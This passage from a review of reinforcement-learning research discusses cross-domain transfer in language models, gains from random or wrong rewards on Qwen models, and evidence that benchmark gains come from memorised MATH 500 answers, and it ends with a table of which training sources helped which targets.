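The chat model was trained without reference answers, yet it improved at mathematics and programming almost as much as the mathematics model did. Chat scores from this team and Tencent's suggest that checkable rewards improve chat only up to a point, and that further improvement requires a chat-specific reward.

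Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may recognise correct reasoning. If so, the chat model received some indirect reward for correctness. Fine-tuning the base model on 5,000 conversations lowered its MATH 500 score to 46.2%, so exposure to conversations alone did not cause the chat model's improvement.

Training on mathematics and then chat gave 83.2% on MATH 500, the best score among the paper's 4-billion-parameter models, but a lower AlpacaEval score than training on chat alone (48.8% against 61.2%). Training on chat and then mathematics also lowered the AlpacaEval score, to 52.2%. Each sequence involved twice as much training as a single run, so the higher mathematics score may come from the extra training rather than the combination.

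### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Many of the transfer results depend on mathematics scores from Qwen models, and those scores can rise for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that a Qwen model improved substantially at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy on MATH 500 rose when rewards were assigned by coin flip, and also when they went to responses matching the model's most common wrong answer. The same rewards improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct little or made it worse.

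As in the earlier template tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, part of the gain only recovered accuracy that an unsuitable prompt template had cost the model.

Random rewards tend to make likely text even likelier, which raises accuracy if the model has memorised the answer. Wu and colleagues, drawing on an analysis by Shao's team, attribute this to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out on average, because random rewards favour no particular response. If a token's probability is 0.85 and the limit is 20%, clipping takes effect below 0.68 or above 1.02. Once the probability drops below 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases but not increases, which pushes it back up. The probability can't reach 1.02, so nothing pushes it down in the same way. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets pushed back from both sides.

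To check whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH 500 problems in training, researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, although it had not been given the full question. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published in May 2025, after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none of the questions.

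Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. The answers were often long decimals, so they gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a true answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

The reward formula includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 210 when the correct answer is 200 earns 1 − 0.5 − 0.025, or 0.475. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, until its typical answer was better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

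The audit is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 saw the MATH 500 questions during pretraining. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that this caused the gains from random rewards, because the new problems also differed from MATH 500 in type and in how the reward worked. Newly written competition problems with ordinary right-or-wrong marking would make a cleaner comparison.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao's team thought that the rewards brought out useful habits that Qwen already had, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect to clipping and entropy, and describes experiments on training data that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. However, the model could still have seen the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the effect to memorisation, which it traces to particular layers of the network. But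 its researchers count every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what the paper is meant to show.

### What this means beyond mathematics

The evidence of leaked answers concerns mathematics because its standard tests are old competition problems, which have been on the web for years with their solutions. Logic puzzles are less exposed because a program can generate new ones after a model's release, and their answers cannot have leaked. Public tests of science or factual knowledge could have leaked as the mathematics tests did, and researchers could check by giving a model part of each question, as Wu and colleagues did.

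Claims that puzzle training improves mathematics are the most vulnerable to test leakage. The audit found signs of leakage in MATH 500, AMC and AIME 2024, which *SynLogic* used to measure transfer, and *Logic-RL* also relied on AMC and AIME. The models' gains may therefore come from better recall of answers they had already seen rather than better reasoning. Comparing two runs from the same model is safer because both start with the same memorised answers, but one kind of training might still bring out more of them.

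Gains from random rewards also make it harder to tell how much learned verifiers and other imperfect rewards help. If a Qwen model improves under a noisy judge, the judge may have contributed little. Training the same model on the same questions with random rewards would show how much it improves without a judge.

### Which sources helped which targets

The table includes gains that may come partly from format or recall.

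| Source of training questions | Helped | Little help or harm | Study | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six domains, one at a time | Mathematics, code and science, mainly on easier tests | Logic, simulation and tables, except from their own questions | Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B base |
| Science, knights and knaves, or Enigmata puzzles | Mathematics | Each other's puzzles | Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B base |
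| Mathematics | General academic subjects | – | Akter and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base |
| General academic subjects | Mathematics | – | Akter and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base |
| Mathematics | Science, programming, planning | Following instructions | Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B base |
| Mathematics | Code | Law, medicine, finance | Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Law, medicine and similar subjects | Mathematics | Code, and their own tests | Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
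| Mathematics | Other domains on average, slightly | – | Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Mathematics, with rules | Programming, and chat up to a point | Science | Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B base |
| Chat, with a reward model | Mathematics, programming, science | – | Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B base |
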